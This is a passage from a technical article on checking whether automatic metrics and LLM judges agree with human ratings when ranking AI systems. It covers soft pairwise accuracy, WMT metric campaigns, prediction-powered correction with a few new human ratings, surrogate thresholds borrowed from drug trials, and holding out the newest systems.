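Pairwise accuracy also penalizes a proxy equally for reversing two nearly equal systems and for reversing two very different ones. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, addressed this by comparing *p*-values instead of orders. For systems *i* and *j*, randomly swap the two systems' human scores on each item, recalculate the difference between their averages, and repeat this 1,000 times. The *p*-value $p^h_{ij}$ is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real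 one. It is near 0 if system *i* is clearly better, near 0.5 if the two are about equal, and near 1 if system *j* is clearly better. The same procedure on the proxy's scores gives $p^x_{ij}$. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) is then

$$\text{SPA}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^h_{ij}-p^x_{ij}\right|\right).$$

Suppose human raters find systems A and B about equal and C clearly worse. The table gives the *p*-values from the human scores and from three proxies.

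| Pair | Human raters | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 | Proxy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| A and C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| B and C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Soft pairwise accuracy | | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Proxies 1 and 2 both rank B above A, but proxy 1 loses little credit because, like the raters, it barely separates the two. Proxy 3 orders every pair correctly but gets the lowest SPA because it barely separates C from the others.

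SPA is harder to interpret than a share of correct pairs. A proxy that was undecided about every pair (*p* = 0.5) would score 0.64 in this example. A proxy can also lose credit for correctly separating two systems when there were too few human ratings to separate them. As the number of items grows, the *p*-values for any two systems that really differ approach 0 or 1, and SPA approaches ordinary pairwise accuracy.

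Thompson and colleagues tested SPA on six language pairs from WMT's 2022 and 2023 campaigns, each with 12 to 15 translation systems. They removed systems at random and checked how closely the ranking of metrics matched the ranking from all the systems. SPA's rankings were more stable than those of pairwise accuracy for all six language pairs. SPA also had narrower confidence intervals for two leading metrics when they reduced the number of text segments.

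On average, SPA produced 31% more significant differences between metrics than pairwise accuracy did. For English to German in 2022, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 distinct scores, while SPA gave each a different score. However, the significance test shuffled the metrics' scores input by input and kept the systems fixed, so the additional differences apply only to those systems. The true ranking of the metrics is unknown, so the researchers could only test stability by comparing each measure with its own ranking on the full data, which doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

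### How WMT scores metrics now

In 2025, Lavie and colleagues used SPA to compare metrics at the system level. At the segment level, they used an accuracy measure that compares only translations of the same text and gives credit for correctly predicted ties. GPT-4.1 had the highest average SPA across 14 language pairs, at 0.85. BLEU averaged 0.77, and a control metric computed from the source text alone averaged 0.51.

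Replacing soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) with pairwise accuracy changed each metric's average by at most 0.033, but it reduced the number of groups of metrics that the significance test could separate from 20 to 10. The test was Deutsch and colleagues' output-by-output permutation test, so some of the 20 groups might not reappear with other systems.

WMT (2026) switched its human ratings to contrastive error span annotation, in which annotators see three systems' translations of a text at the same time, mark the errors in each, and score each from 0 to 100. Before the August deadline, WMT had announced that it would compare metrics' scores with these ratings at both the segment and the system level, but it had not announced the formulas. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, part of a conference on spoken language translation, names SPA as its system-level measure.

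WMT's other 2026 tasks test metrics on single outputs. In a new task, WMT uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no labels, to rank metrics on how well they identify error-free segments. For metrics that mark errors, WMT measures the overlap with the annotators' marks, weighting major errors four times as much as minor ones. These results can help a publisher decide which translations need an editor, but they don't show how well a metric ranks systems.

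The organizers have also changed how they choose systems for people to rate. In 2025 they used automatic metrics to help select the systems, so metrics influenced the sample later used to test metrics. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would rate every system in the 2026 task.

### Correcting the proxy with a few new ratings

A developer who wants to know how good a new system is can avoid relying on an old correlation. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, corrects the proxy with a few human ratings of the new system itself:

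1. Run the system on the whole test set and score every output with the proxy.
2. Choose some of the outputs at random and have people rate them.
3. Subtract the proxy's average on those outputs from the human average. The result estimates the proxy's error on this system.
4. Add that estimate to the proxy's average on the unrated outputs.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and people rate 100 of them on a 100-point scale. Those 100 outputs average 70 from people and 77 from the proxy, so the proxy overrates them by an estimated 7 points. The proxy's average on the other 900 is 78, and subtracting 7 gives a corrected score of 71. The table adds 95% intervals, assuming that human and proxy scores each have a standard deviation of 20 and that their correlation across outputs is 0.8.

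| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone, 1,000 outputs | 77.9 | 76.7 to 79.1 |
| Human ratings alone, 100 outputs | 70.0 | 66.1 to 73.9 |
| Both, with the full correction | 71.0 | 68.2 to 73.8 |
| Both, with the proxy weighted by 0.72 | 70.7 | 68.2 to 73.3 |

Using the proxy alone gives the narrowest interval, but the proxy's uncorrected bias shifts it away from the true value. The last row weights the proxy to minimize variance, which gives an interval as narrow as one from about 236 human ratings without a proxy.

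To compare two systems, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the correction to differences. Let $D^h_j$ be the difference between the two systems' human scores on input *j*, and $D^x_j$ the difference between their proxy scores. With *L* rated and *U* unrated inputs, the estimated difference in quality is

$$\frac1L\sum_{\text{rated}}D^h_j+\lambda\left(\frac1U\sum_{\text{unrated}}D^x_j-\frac1L\sum_{\text{rated}}D^x_j\right).$$

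The human ratings provide the basic estimate, and the proxy adjusts it in case the rated inputs were unusually favorable to one system. The weight λ scales this adjustment. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the proxy is badly biased. Suppose people put a new system 1 point behind on the rated inputs, while the proxy puts it 5 points ahead on those inputs and 4 points ahead on the unrated ones. The full adjustment (λ = 1) adds 4 − 5 = −1 to the human estimate of −1, which gives −2.

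#### Coverage and power

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT data sets with 11 to 17 systems each. They treated the average difference in human ratings over a full data set as the truth, then repeatedly drew 20 to 200 rated inputs and 800 unrated ones to see how well each method estimated it.

GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, produced intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time when used alone. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals a little, and MetricX, a stronger metric, narrowed them much more.

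On Czech-to-Ukrainian translation with 80 rated inputs, the corrected test also detected real differences between systems more often than human ratings alone, whatever the size of the difference. The metric alone, used on all 880 inputs, had less power than the 80 human ratings for some differences because it was biased for some pairs of systems.

With very few human ratings, the standard version of the corrected test produced too many false positives in simulations with heavy-tailed scores, because a few ratings give poor estimates of the variance. A permutation version was more reliable but had less power. It also helps to have people rate both systems on the same inputs. Using different inputs for each system would have raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the data set.

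#### Ranking metrics by the ratings they save

When many inputs have no human ratings, the share of human ratings that a metric saves when comparing two systems is the squared correlation between $D^h_j$ and $D^x_j$ across inputs. Gao and colleagues average this share over all pairs of systems and call the result the prediction-powered saving ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means that evaluators need about 40% fewer human ratings for the same precision.

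The saving ratio and agreement on system rankings measure different things. In the earlier variance model, a proxy with no system bias and independent noise reached a system-level correlation of 0.98 with 500 items, but its saving ratio would be zero because it cannot tell which of two systems did better on a particular input. A proxy with a constant bias toward one company's systems could have a high saving ratio, since the correction removes the bias. Even a metric that is negatively correlated with human scores can save ratings, because λ can be negative. The saving ratio therefore ranked metrics quite differently from system-level measures such as SPA.

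It also separated more metrics than SPA on all six data sets. On Japanese-to-English translation, it found significant differences in 500 of 595 pairs of metrics, compared with 338 for SPA. These tests also kept the systems fixed.

#### What the correction costs

The correction does not depend on the proxy's past performance, because the new human ratings measure the proxy's error on the system being evaluated. This holds even if the developer optimized the system against the proxy, as long as people rate a random sample of the optimized system's outputs. If the proxy has become less accurate, the intervals widen but the estimate remains unbiased. The proxy's past correlation with human ratings is useful only for guessing how many new ratings to collect.

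The method requires new human ratings for every new system, and many of them when systems have similar scores. Suppose two systems differ by one point and the differences on single inputs have a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting the gap with 80% power takes about 3,100 rated inputs. A saving ratio of 0.4 reduces this to about 1,900, provided that unrated inputs far outnumber rated ones. The method also treats the human ratings as correct, so any rater bias remains. Dai and colleagues call the combination of human and model ratings promising but controversial, partly because its benefit depends on how the evaluators prompt the model.

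### Borrowing from drug trials

Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure or tumor growth that stand in for outcomes such as survival. A surrogate can mislead about a treatment even when it predicts how individual patients will do. Irregular heartbeats, for example, are a warning sign of sudden death after a heart attack, but when doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress them in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

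Statisticians therefore validate a surrogate across many randomized trials, where each trial provides one data point. They plot the treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the real outcome and check how well one predicts the other. For AI systems, a patient corresponds to a single output, and a trial corresponds to a comparison of two systems. The proxy gap Δ*X* plays the part of the effect on the surrogate and the human gap Δ*H* the effect on the outcome:

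$$\Delta H=\alpha+\beta\,\Delta X+\text{error}.$$

Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect in 2006, defined as the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the 95% prediction interval for the effect on the outcome in a new trial excludes zero. For a proxy, it would be the smallest score gap between two systems that lets a developer conclude that people would prefer the higher-scoring one.

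Suppose people's gaps average 0.8 times the proxy's gaps (β = 0.8, α = 0), and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose also that the proxy gaps in the study average 5 points, with a standard deviation of 3.

| Independent comparisons | Smallest proxy gap that predicts a human difference |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 10 | 6.1 points |
| 20 | 5.4 points |
| No limit | 4.9 points |

With five comparisons, no gap is large enough, because the data are compatible with a slope of zero. Even with unlimited comparisons, the threshold would be 4.9 points, because the proxy's errors on individual comparisons would remain. A developer whose typical improvement is 1 point could see from this threshold that the proxy cannot confirm it, which a correlation coefficient would show less directly.

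WMT's thresholds for metric gaps, such as 3.0 points for BLEU, are the closest equivalent in translation. They differ slightly in that they predict whether the human difference will be statistically significant, which depends on how many ratings people provide. When Lavie and colleagues tested the BLEU threshold by cross-validation, its predictions were correct 86% to 92% of the time. If they split the data by pair rather than by system, the same system could appear in both the fitting and the testing data, and those figures would overstate the threshold's accuracy on new systems.

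This overlap is the main obstacle to copying the medical method. Separate trials usually enroll different patients, whereas the 45 pairs from ten systems all draw on the same ten sets of outputs. Ten systems provide only five comparisons that share no system. It would be better to compare successive versions of a product from each of many developers. Twenty developers would provide 20 comparisons of the kind that matter in practice, though shared base models would still make some of them related.

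Comparisons of AI systems also have an advantage over drug trials, because both systems can answer the same inputs, while a patient usually receives only one treatment. But a threshold from ordinary systems may fail for systems trained to raise the proxy score, just as a threshold from one class of drugs may fail for a class that works differently.

### Holding out the newest systems

When developers validate a proxy on a random mix of old and new systems, a single correlation can hide weaker agreement with human ratings on the new ones. Splitting the systems by release date imitates actual use more closely. The developers choose the prompt, the judge model and any cutoffs using only systems released before a certain date, then freeze them and collect human ratings for later systems.

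The GenEval re-check has enough data to try this. Five of its eight image models came out by the end of 2024. A straight line fitted to those five predicts the human score from the GenEval score, and the table shows its predictions for the three models from 2025.

| Model | Predicted human score | Actual human score | Error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 90.1 | 87.7 | +2.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 93.7 | 92.4 | +1.3 |
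| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 85.5 | 93.1 | −7.6 |

The line predicts two of the new models well but ranks the best one last. However, the line is fitted to only five models, and the 95% prediction interval for Gemini extends 13.4 points on each side, so an error of 7.6 points is not clear evidence that GenEval had changed. Much of GenEval's growing gap was predictable from older models, since the line reduces Gemini's gap from 17.7 points to 7.6.

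Three held-out models are too few for a useful rank correlation. Collecting enough ratings to estimate the proxy's error on each one separately, as in prediction-powered evaluation, is more informative. Repeating comparisons between frozen pairs of models can show whether the raters' standards changed over time.

WMT's yearly campaigns resemble a date split because they apply existing metrics to new translation systems. For English to German in 2022, COMET-22 had an SPA of 0.77 and BLEU 0.61. Over 14 language pairs in 2025, the public COMET-22 model averaged 0.71 and BLEU 0.77.

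Tuning systems on metrics explains part of this reversal. Lavie and colleagues repeated the 2025 analysis with only general-purpose language models and public translation services, which developers are unlikely to have tuned this way. COMET-22 then rose to 0.77, matching BLEU. The 2025 campaign also used different languages and longer, harder texts, so the release dates of the systems cannot explain the whole change.

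A date split tests only one past transition. Repeating it with several cutoff dates would show whether the proxy usually continues to agree with human ratings when new systems appear, but each cutoff needs human ratings from after that date.

### What a validation report should state

A reader can judge how far a validation extends if it reports the following:

- **Number and relatedness of systems.** The report should name the systems, their developers and any shared base models, and repeat the main result with one system per family.
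- **Spread in quality.** The range and standard deviation of the human averages show how easy the systems were to rank. If one or two systems are far from the rest, readers need the result with and without them.
- **An interval over systems.** The report should say whether the interval accounts for the choice of systems, items or both, and how many versions of the proxy the developers tried.
- **Results among the closest systems.** The useful figure is the share of pairs in the right order among systems as close as those that users will compare, together with the number of such pairs.
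- **A date for re-checking.** The report should give the date of the human ratings, the exact version of the proxy, and the date by which someone will collect new ratings.

Suppose an LLM judge has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with human raters over 12 models but correctly orders only five of the nine closest pairs. A reader who sees both figures would know not to use the judge to choose between two similar models.

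The re-check should come sooner if the judge model, the kind of system or the rating method changes. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, faced a change in rating method when they built an LLM judge for WMT's new task of finding error-free translations. They had to choose a cutoff score using ratings from earlier campaigns, but WMT would test it against the new contrastive ratings. They therefore chose a prompt whose accuracy changed little when the cutoff moved, instead of the one with the highest accuracy at a single cutoff. This reduces the harm from a poorly placed cutoff, but the cutoff still has to be checked against the new ratings.
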